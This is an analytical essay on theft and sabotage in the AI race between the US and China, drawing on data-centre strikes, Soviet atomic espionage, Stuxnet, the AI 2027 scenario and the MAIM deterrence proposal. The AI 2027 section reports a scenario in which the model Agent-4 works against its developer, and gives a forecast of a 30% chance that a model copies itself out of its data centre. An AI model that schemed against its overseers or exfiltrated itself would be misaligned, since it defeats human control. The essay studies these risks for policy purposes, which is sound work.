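If a strike disables a share *s* of a developer's compute for *T* months, and progress is proportional to compute, the developer loses about *s* × *T* months of progress. Losing a quarter of its compute for six months would set it back about six weeks. Losing a third for a year would set it back four months, which could erase an American company's lead over its Chinese rivals, according to the lower estimates of that lead for 2026.

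The loss would be smaller if the developer kept building elsewhere. If its total compute grew fivefold a year, about as fast as the training compute of frontier models, the missing third would be only a fifteenth of the compute it had planned to have by the end of the year. The delay would then be about two months instead of four. The developer could also avoid the delay by moving chips from serving customers to training, but it would lose revenue.

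Other factors suggest a longer delay. The developer's biggest run may need the site that was hit, and a smaller cluster would take longer to finish it. Attackers also strike repeatedly. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. A person familiar with the company's systems told The Bell that losing one need not be critical, but losing three could endanger core services, according to UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

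A single successful strike would therefore probably delay a leading developer by a few weeks to a few months. An attacker would most likely have to hit several of the developer's main sites, or hit the same ones repeatedly, to erase an eight-month lead.

### What is different about a frontier developer

All these attacks took place in open wars. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already bombing their enemies or their enemies' allies, and they added data centres to targets that included refineries, ports and power stations. By contrast, a Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas would risk starting a war between two nuclear powers. The strikes of 2026 are good evidence that data centres are fragile, but they are weak evidence that a state would attack one in peacetime to catch up in AI.

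A data centre's exposure to attack also depends on its location. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* cites an estimate by Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex Ukraine, that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones. The main American sites are thousands of kilometres from China, but that distance wouldn't protect them from drones launched by agents inside the United States, the method Ukraine used against Russian air bases in 2025. American developers are also expanding into places within Iran's reach. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, for example, are among the companies behind Stargate, a planned AI data centre in the Emirates.

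Most of the strikes disrupted ordinary cloud services, and nobody has reported that any of them halted a frontier training run. Such a run would be harder to move than most of the work at Yandex or AWS. Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) found that malicious bots moved to other networks after the October strikes, but far fewer sites could host a training run that needs tens of thousands of connected chips.

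### Remote, hardened and duplicate sites

Security standards for data centres mostly deal with intruders, not attacks from the air. Some protection is cheap. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, told *Scientific American* that operators could build screens around generators and ventilation equipment and hang nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance. Radar and cameras can detect approaching drones, but aviation law generally forbids companies from jamming them or shooting them down without permission.

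Ukraine's digital minister said the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. Russian members of parliament want to do the same, and a vice-president of the state telecoms company Rostelecom called for a data vault for the apocalypse, according to Veja's *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia*. Underground sites would suit a bank's records better than a gigawatt of chips, because the operator has to bring the chips' heat to the surface through cooling equipment that remains exposed.

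Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks want states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They suggest building AI data centres in remote places, which DatacenterDynamics reports is meant to spare bystanders. Its account of the proposal includes no estimate of the cost. A remote site would need its own power supply or long transmission lines, fast network links and staff willing to live there. It might also be no safer. Martin counts remoteness among the reasons data centres are vulnerable to attack from the air, and an attacker that expects to kill nobody may be more willing to strike.

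Spreading compute across more sites protects the work itself. To lose any one of *n* equal sites without slowing down, a developer needs *n*/(*n* − 1) times the compute it would otherwise use. That is twice as much with two sites, 25% more with five and 11% more with ten. To withstand the loss of three sites out of six, as Yandex had to, it would need twice as much.

A developer in a race is unlikely to leave that many chips idle as insurance, since it could use them to extend its lead. Encrypted backups at other sites and spare power and cooling equipment cost much less than spare chips, and could shorten a delay, though they wouldn't prevent one.

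## What theft and sabotage did to two nuclear programmes

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex are too recent to know how many months of delay they caused, and nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model. Historians have had longer to study two operations against nuclear programmes. In the 1940s Soviet spies stole the design of the American atomic bomb, which probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years. From about 2007 the Stuxnet malware, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably delayed Iran by less than three months, and some analysts doubt that it caused any delay.

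### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who fled to Britain, began giving secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on the British bomb project. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the American bombs. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, had separately reported the main idea behind the bomb, and a machinist named David Greenglass supplied rough sketches. Historians revealed a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

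This information helped the Soviet Union long before it could build anything. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote in 1943 that espionage let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had security officers listening to phone calls and reading mail. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spy at Los Alamos, and that nobody would have mentioned the spies during the first five years of the atomic age. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

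### Why plutonium set the pace

That bomb closely followed the American design. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin, preferred one that the Americans had already shown to work.

The Soviet Union took about four years to build a bomb whose design it already had, testing it 49 months after the first American test. The Americans had needed only about three years from the army's takeover of their project in 1942 to their first test, and they had started without a working design.

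Much of the Soviet effort went into making plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium, and a chemical plant separates it. In 1945 the Soviet Union had very little uranium, so it had to find deposits, open mines and build an industry to process the ore. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) starts the story of the Soviet bomb with a radium mine in Central Asia instead of the spies. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first bomb did not start up until June 1948, and it took about another year to produce enough.

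Spies could describe a reactor but could not supply the tonnes of uranium it needed. Some of the Soviet supply came from Germany, where troops found more than a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds in 1945. The bomb's chief designer, Yuli Khariton, recalled Kurchatov telling him that this uranium had saved about a year. If that is right, it may have saved about as much time as the stolen design.

### How much time the theft saved

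The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet bomb, thought that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen secrets. The usual estimate is that the theft saved one to two years. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

Without espionage, the Soviet Union would have been 61 to 73 months behind the United States instead of 49. The theft shortened the gap by a fifth to a third.

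The Soviet physicists' own design gives a rough check on how much time the theft saved. They tested it in September 1951, about two years after their copy of the American bomb. The true saving could be smaller than that gap, because work on the copy may have delayed their own design, or larger, because they learned from building and testing the copy.

American forecasts are a poor guide to how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to MiGFlug's popular history *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. The test came almost four years before that date, but the spies were not responsible for the whole difference. Many Western politicians and officers regarded the Soviet Union as scientifically backward, according to The New York Review of Books, so they also underestimated what it could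 do without stolen secrets.

Distrust reduced what the Soviet Union gained from espionage. Beria feared that the Americans might be planting false information, and Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his suggestions came from. Soviet scientists had to check much of the stolen material with their own calculations and experiments, which was possible because the country already had good nuclear physicists.

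Iran got less out of a stolen design. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces the centrifuges at Natanz to a European model of around 1970 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole. Iran was experimenting with machines from Khan's network by 1987, but it never got the design to run reliably, and its centrifuges produced at most half their theoretical output. Pakistan apparently had much less trouble with the same design. Khan had worked in the European centrifuge industry, so Pakistan got his experience along with the drawings.

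### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at very high speed. Iran's centrifuges were fragile, and around a tenth of them could fail in a normal year, so a few more failures would not have looked strange. To cope with these failures, engineers at Natanz had built a system that shut off a failing centrifuge while the others kept running.

An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007. It interfered with valves in only six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors in short attacks weeks apart.

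During the destruction, the operators' screens showed normal readings recorded weeks earlier. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reports that the plant's managers were convinced human error had caused the damage.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked this out from the reports of international inspectors. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a manufacturing fault. Iran admitted only that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

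Security experts in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in 2010, after it had spread beyond Iran. By then it had gone undetected for about three years, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*.

### How much time Iran lost

Albright and colleagues concluded that the attackers had failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge at Natanz, but might have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number and slow Iran down without being noticed. Output of enriched uranium rose while Iran was replacing the machines, but it stayed far below the plant's design capacity. By October 2011 it had reached about 150 kilograms a month, though *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve this than in the previous year.

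The inspectors reported that Iran had 28 cascades enriching uranium in August 2009 and 23 a year later. If Stuxnet caused the whole drop, and each cascade produced the same amount, Iran lost about 18% of its output for up to a year, or roughly two months of production. The loss would be larger if Iran would otherwise have expanded the plant. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University put the setback at under three months.

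The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. The Cato Institute, which quotes him, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she argued that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, while the belief abroad that the programme had suffered a major setback let Iran carry on quietly.

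Iran's stockpile kept growing, so Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but Barzashka concedes that the stockpile might have grown faster without it. Her claim that Iran benefited from Stuxnet is harder to support, because Iran had plenty of other reasons to improve its security. Most of the evidence is consistent with either no delay or a delay of two or three months.

The attack was expensive for such a small result. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, his exchange with Lucas Kello, Lindsay points out that the Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what the intelligence agencies had already spent on staff and equipment. Iran got expert advice and software fixes free from security researchers around the world. Slayton thinks most of the attackers' money went on learning how the plant worked, because engineers pass on much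 of that knowledge in person and never write it down.

The attackers also deliberately limited the damage, since a catastrophic breakdown would have exposed them. But delay may not have been their only aim. According to Aanonsen, President Bush wanted an alternative to relying on diplomacy or supporting an Israeli air strike. If Stuxnet helped to postpone a war, it was worth more to him than delaying Iran's enrichment by a few months.

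The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme did not stay settled. Zetter reports that an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and another blast damaged centrifuges there in April 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked the site.

### Sabotage that makes engineers doubt themselves

Stuxnet also did harm beyond the centrifuges it broke. Before Iranian officials knew what was causing the failures, they fired scientists and shut down large parts of the plant. In *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) model this kind of sabotage mathematically. In their model, a government keeps paying for a project and enduring sanctions only while it thinks the project is likely enough to succeed. Hidden sabotage makes success look less likely, so the government may give up on a project that would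 have worked.

The effect weakens once the government expects sabotage. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its engineers are good enough. Good engineers have a bad year 20% of the time and poor ones 80% of the time. After one bad year, the government should lower its estimate that the engineers are good to 20%. But if it also thought there was a 50% chance that a saboteur had ruined the year, whatever the engineers did, the estimate should fall only to 40%.

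Vićić and colleagues find that in the extreme case the attacker gains nothing from hidden sabotage but has to continue anyway. If it stopped, a target expecting sabotage would see fewer failures and become more confident.

An AI developer that takes sabotage seriously should likewise be slower to abandon a promising idea after a bad training run. But suspecting its own staff could also do damage.

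### How far AI resembles a bomb programme

Stealing algorithmic insights is the closest equivalent in AI to what Fuchs did, because the thief still has to obtain compute, just as the Soviet Union still had to obtain plutonium, and neither can be copied. An AI developer would probably benefit sooner, though, because it can try a stolen training method on the chips it already has, whereas the Soviet Union had no reactor in 1945.

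Model weights are a finished product that can be copied and run on any suitable chips, so stealing them is more like stealing a working bomb than stealing the plans for one. A thief with enough chips could catch up with the stolen model within days, while Soviet spies closed at most a third of their country's gap. The Soviet case therefore understates the immediate gain from stealing weights.

The nuclear comparison overstates how long the gain from theft lasts. The Soviet Union could end the American monopoly in 1949 with a 1945 design because the bomb could still destroy a city. GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, would be of little use to a competitor in 2026. To keep up with the AI frontier, a thief would have to steal every new generation of models, so a spy who stays inside a company for years might be worth more to a rival than a single break-in.

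Sabotage could matter more in AI than it did at Natanz for the same reason. A three-month delay made little difference to a nuclear programme that had been running for decades, but the same delay could erase most of a four-month lead over the best Chinese developers. Iran could also build centrifuges faster than they broke, whereas an AI developer could not replace destroyed chips nearly that quickly.

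Hiding sabotage for three years would probably be harder in AI. Leading developers compare their models with their rivals' every few months, and a developer whose models kept falling short would have reason to look for a cause. The attackers at Natanz also had years to study a plant that kept using the same obsolete centrifuge. AI developers change their chips, code and training methods much more often, so much of what an attacker learned over years of preparation would be out of date.

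## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario

Theft could be far more valuable in AI than in the nuclear cases, because a stolen model might help the thief build the next one. AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario published in April 2025, follows a theft of this kind month by month. In the scenario, the theft happens in February 2027.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. To avoid singling out real companies, they call the leading American developer OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one DeepCent. They consider their account of the years up to 2026 much better grounded than their account of later years, which includes the theft and all its consequences.

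### From six months behind to two

In mid-2026 of the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent. It sends most new chips to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the researchers will eventually live.

China's spies already steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets regularly. The weights are harder to get, and the spies may manage it only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose when to steal a model. They decide not to take Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, and to wait for a better one, though it may be out of reach by the time it exists.

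By January 2027 they have a better target in Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, whereas Agent-1 could double it. The scenario calls this speedup the AI R&D progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, a week of research yields as much algorithmic progress as three weeks without AI. Compute grows no faster than before, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

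China steals Agent-2 in February. The attackers use an insider's credentials to get into the servers and copy the model in pieces from many machines in under two hours. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network raises the alarm, but too late. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. It has OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but they are of little use to a country without a major AI project.

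The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute into the zone and cut the zone off from outside networks. DeepCent spends about a month getting the stolen model to run well on its mixture of older chips, and then uses it for research.

The multipliers below come from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), one of several supplements that explain the scenario's numbers.

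| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | How far DeepCent trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | About six months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | Not given |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | Two months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | Three months (in November) |

The theft saves DeepCent a great deal of computing. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates that training Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 arithmetic operations. In February 2027 the Chinese zone has the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 30 to 40% of that speed, the usual range in Dean's estimates, the whole zone would need nine to thirteen months to train such a model.

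DeepCent can't keep up after the theft, mainly because it has half of OpenBrain's compute. In August it is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace. If it had moved at that pace since February, it would be three months behind. In the scenario it is only two months behind, which seems reasonable because a remaining spy has told China how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. The US government catches that spy in August, and by November the gap is three months.

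The theft greatly reduces China's lag in months, but OpenBrain makes much more progress per month in 2027 than in 2026. A six-month lag at a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 equals 9 to 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, while a two-month lag at a multiplier of 10 to 25 equals 20 to 50 months. By that measure, DeepCent is further behind in August 2027 than it was before the theft, though it would be even further behind without Agent-2.

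The smaller gap also affects what OpenBrain does about safety. In September its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and the team wants to stop using it. The managers hesitate because DeepCent is just two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The argument for carrying on would have been much weaker if OpenBrain had been a year ahead.

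### How Dean rates each side's security

RAND's five security levels describe how well a company protects its weights. Dean uses one set of levels for weights and another for algorithmic secrets, and gives both a numerical test. For example, a company is at level 4 for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping a state's standard operation from stealing its best model within two months. It is at level 4 for secrets if it has the same chance of keeping such an operation from getting more than 1 kilobyte (about 170 words) of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's research.

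The two-month limit makes sense when a model is soon out of date, but it excludes a theft that takes ten weeks. And if each attempt has the remaining 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts succeeds is just over half.

Dean expects secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. He says stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but his figures, 1 kilobyte for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, give a ratio of two billion. In 2024, about 1,000 employees of a leading American company knew enough to repeat important secrets from memory. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get some of them.

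He also estimates how many people with privileged access are leaking to the other side, as willing spies or under pressure. Privileged access means authorised access to more than a tenth of the 20 most important kilobytes from the past 30 days.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
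| OpenBrain, people with access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| OpenBrain, people leaking | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepCent, weights level | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets level | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepCent, people with access | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| DeepCent, people leaking | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The starting rate of 0.5% is Dean's estimate for the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, which would mean five spies. Historians have identified four at Los Alamos, but one of them, the machinist David Greenglass, may not have belonged in the top thousand. There may also have been spies nobody has found. The rate is a reasonable guess based on very few cases.

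Both sides reduce leaks mainly by letting fewer people know about the work. They can do this only because AI has taken over most of the research. A real company that still needed its staff for research would probably stop making progress if it cut the number who know about the work from 2,000 to 300 in four months, as OpenBrain does.

OpenBrain goes from weights level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months, with help from the American government and from AI systems that are better than people at computer security. China gets there a few months earlier, because its project is in one place and it began worrying about American sabotage in 2026. (Dean's text has OpenBrain reaching secrets level 5 in 2028, slightly later than his table does.)

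### What the security professionals thought

Dean based some of these numbers on polls at two AI security workshops. Of the 27 people polled in Berkeley in November 2024, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and 63% thought no company would reach RAND's level 5 without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help. 56% doubted that a whole frontier project could reach level 5 in under six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of over $100 billion.

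In January 2025, ten people gave probabilities at a second session.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| The US government would discover a state's theft of frontier weights in 2027 within a month | 46.9% |
| If it found that China had stolen a very capable hacking model, it would urgently bring security up to level 5 within six months | 32.8% |
| The Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, will reach level 5 before 2028 | 41.5% |
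| At least one of 200 top researchers in an American government project would be leaking to a foreign state, despite vetting | 51% |
| The same for a Chinese project | 31.7% |

The twelve-month estimate comes partly from the second answer. If reaching level 5 within six months is unlikely, a year seems a fair guess. But the participants also thought it more likely than not that a site like Stargate would not reach level 5 before 2028, and that the government would take more than a month to discover a theft. Dean raised the probabilities of reaching level 5 by then and of discovering a theft within a month, because AI advances faster in the scenario, and governments pay more attention to it, than the participants may have assumed. The adjustment is defensible, but it makes OpenBrain's recovery from the theft look easier than the participants expected.

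If each researcher's chance of leaking is independent, the last two answers imply that about one researcher in 280 would be leaking in an American project and one in 520 in a Chinese one. Dean's peak rate of one in 100 for both countries is higher, but it applies to companies that haven't yet vetted their staff so strictly. Ten people is a very small sample, and people who attend AI security workshops are probably more worried about theft than most.

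### How much each side sabotages the other

Dean measures sabotage by how much it lowers the other side's multiplier. In August 2027 American attacks reduce DeepCent's multiplier by 10%, so it is 10 when it would otherwise have been 11.1. Chinese attacks reduce OpenBrain's by 3%, from about 25.8 to 25. Dean's worked example applies the 10% to OpenBrain by mistake. This measure covers only algorithmic research, not damage to data centres.

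| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Sabotage begins in 2026 with small attempts to poison training data. After the theft, both sides launch cyberattacks on each other's projects. At first they try to stay hidden, since an undiscovered fault can delay a project for weeks or months. Later they care less about secrecy, but AI systems on both sides are also repairing weaknesses faster.

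The 40% figure comes from another question to the ten workshop participants, about AI systems' hacking horizons. A system's hacking horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a team of five top professionals. The participants thought that the United States would need a horizon about 23 times China's to extend its lead by a month over three months of mutual sabotage. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's horizon is four times DeepCent's in August and fifty times in December, so sabotage is most useful to the side that is already ahead.

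One contributor later said the story assumed instead that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out. That fits Dean's numbers up to April, when they differ by one percentage point, but not those for December. The contributor also called the subject under-explored and was quite unsure whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

The story could change a great deal if attack were easier. If each side cut the other's algorithmic progress by 40%, for example, their relative speeds would stay the same, but the algorithmic work that takes ten months in the scenario, from the theft to December, would take almost seventeen. Both countries would have more time to negotiate and improve their security, and thieves would have more time to try again.

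Open attack remains a last resort in the scenario. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

### Why China steals only one model

Some readers thought it naive to assume that China, with spies inside OpenBrain, would steal the weights only once. The contributor who discussed sabotage agreed that China might well take Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and said the choice had been a toss-up. He gave two main reasons for including only one theft in the scenario. OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower to prepare, and if China were only two or three months behind, it would gain too little from another theft to make it worthwhile.

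The second reason is weak because, in the scenario, China's leaders believe that small differences in AI will soon mean critical gaps in military power. Some want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. Two months of OpenBrain's progress in August 2027 would be very valuable to them.

The first reason depends largely on file size. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and after the theft OpenBrain closes many of its fast outside connections, so copying Agent-3 the same way would take over three months. American intelligence expects to notice China preparing for anything more ambitious.

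Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, initially defended this reasoning but is now less confident in it. He guesses that China would have stolen at least what reinforcement learning had added to Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights of one of them. Developers are moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves may be able to compress what they take. If most of a model's value comes from reinforcement learning, a thief could use distillation to transfer much of that value to its own model.

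Dean's forecast partly supports Greenblatt, because the best model shrinks from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December. If copying the larger file took three months, copying the smaller one at the same speed would take about six weeks, which is within Dean's two-month limit. OpenBrain would have to keep tightening its defences to maintain the same level of security.

Greenblatt also points out that OpenBrain makes only three main models before its security becomes very good. A single theft therefore takes a third of them. Progress is so fast that an operation needing months of preparation can happen only a few times. A slower race would favour the thief, unless the defender used the extra time better.

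OpenBrain's defences create a risk of their own. By September it relies on Agent-4, the model its safety team distrusts, to protect its network, partly out of fear of Chinese spies. Dean estimates a 30% chance that OpenBrain's best model will be able to copy itself out of the data centre by December, even with weights level 5 in place.

### How the assumptions compare with 2026

The scenario's six-month gap between the countries has held up well, since most estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. Its figure of about 12% for China's share of the world's compute is also close to the Epoch AI estimate of 11.5% cited in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe rather than to AI 2027. But that estimate measures electrical power, and China's older chips do less work per watt. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about sixteen times as much computing power as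 China, more than twice the ratio possible if China had 12% of the world's total.

The scenario's assumption that one American company has a clear lead has held up less well. OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but in May 2026 the best public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were too close to rank. A real thief could therefore steal from whichever leading company was easiest to rob, so level 5 security at one company would not protect the country's lead.

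China had not merged its AI research by late 2026 either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing competing models. Dean expected Chinese developers to keep releasing their model weights until they were close to the frontier, but Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

The largest omission from AI 2027 is distillation, because the public record to late 2026 includes several alleged distillation campaigns but no confirmed theft of frontier weights. In the scenario, OpenBrain prevents ordinary distillation by keeping Agent-2 private. Real companies have mostly sold access to their best models within months, so Chinese developers have had less need to steal the weights.

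Outsiders can't easily check the scenario's security levels. OpenBrain reaches RAND's level 3 during 2026, but RAND's levels have no official test. The people who got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 reached only the running model, so the breach doesn't show how well Anthropic guards its weights. Sabotage is just as hard to check. Dean puts the slowdowns it causes in 2026 at 1 or 2%, which no developer could distinguish from ordinary bad luck.

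Rohin Shah pointed out that Dean's figures had DeepCent reaching weights level 3 slightly earlier than the story implied. The scenario's authors agreed but left the figures unchanged because the difference was small. In July 2025 they pushed their median forecast for an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers back by a year and a half. In November they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

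A later date would give real companies more time to secure their models before a theft mattered as much as it does in the story. It would also delay the AI systems that let OpenBrain cut its informed staff to 100 people and reach level 5 within a year.

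## The proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage

In the AI 2027 scenario, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects, and both keep racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month before the scenario, argued that the threat of sabotage could stop such a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data.

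*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper predicts that if one state tries to gain sole control of it, rivals will sabotage the project, and that states that know this will hold back. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

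### Why a rival's project looks like a threat

A state's superintelligence project could endanger its rivals whether or not the state keeps control of the AI. With control, the state could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including ways to disable nuclear arsenals. If the state loses control, the AI could threaten every country. Promises wouldn't reassure rivals much, because a state that controls superintelligence could break them without consequences. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for what foreign governments might fear, that a country will use its AI advantage to threaten their survival.

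In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that one country would gain so much power. They point out that the United States and China have been only months apart, that China could probably steal a model if it fell behind, and that nuclear powers could protect enough weapons to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of months could become overwhelming during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain's two-month lead in August 2027 equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

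For MAIM to work, a rival only has to believe in the danger. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. One of his reasons for doubt is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

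### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that a threatened state could take.

| Step | What the attacker does | Closest public case by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Finds out what the rival is building and how far it has got | Linwei Ding's theft from Google, with no proven link to a government |
| Covert degradation | Tampers with data, weights or software so that the model disappoints | Stuxnet in Iran; an intern's sabotage at ByteDance |
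| Open cyberattack | Disables a data centre's cooling or power | None known against a frontier developer |
| Strike | Destroys the data centre | The 2026 attacks in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, all in wartime |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | None known over AI |

They think strikes would probably be unnecessary, because the milder steps should work. Delaney's list goes further and includes assassinating researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States, which could wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years.

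Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "the default" because, in their view, states are already in this position, whether or not anyone planned it. AI companies are easy to spy on, and their data centres are too big to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

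They also recommend preserving this vulnerability and making it less dangerous. States should tell one another how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should develop better cyberweapons so that they don't need to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities in case missiles are used anyway. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing company secrets.

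### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a condition for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let *V* be the value of a successful strike, π the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. The strike pays only if

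*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

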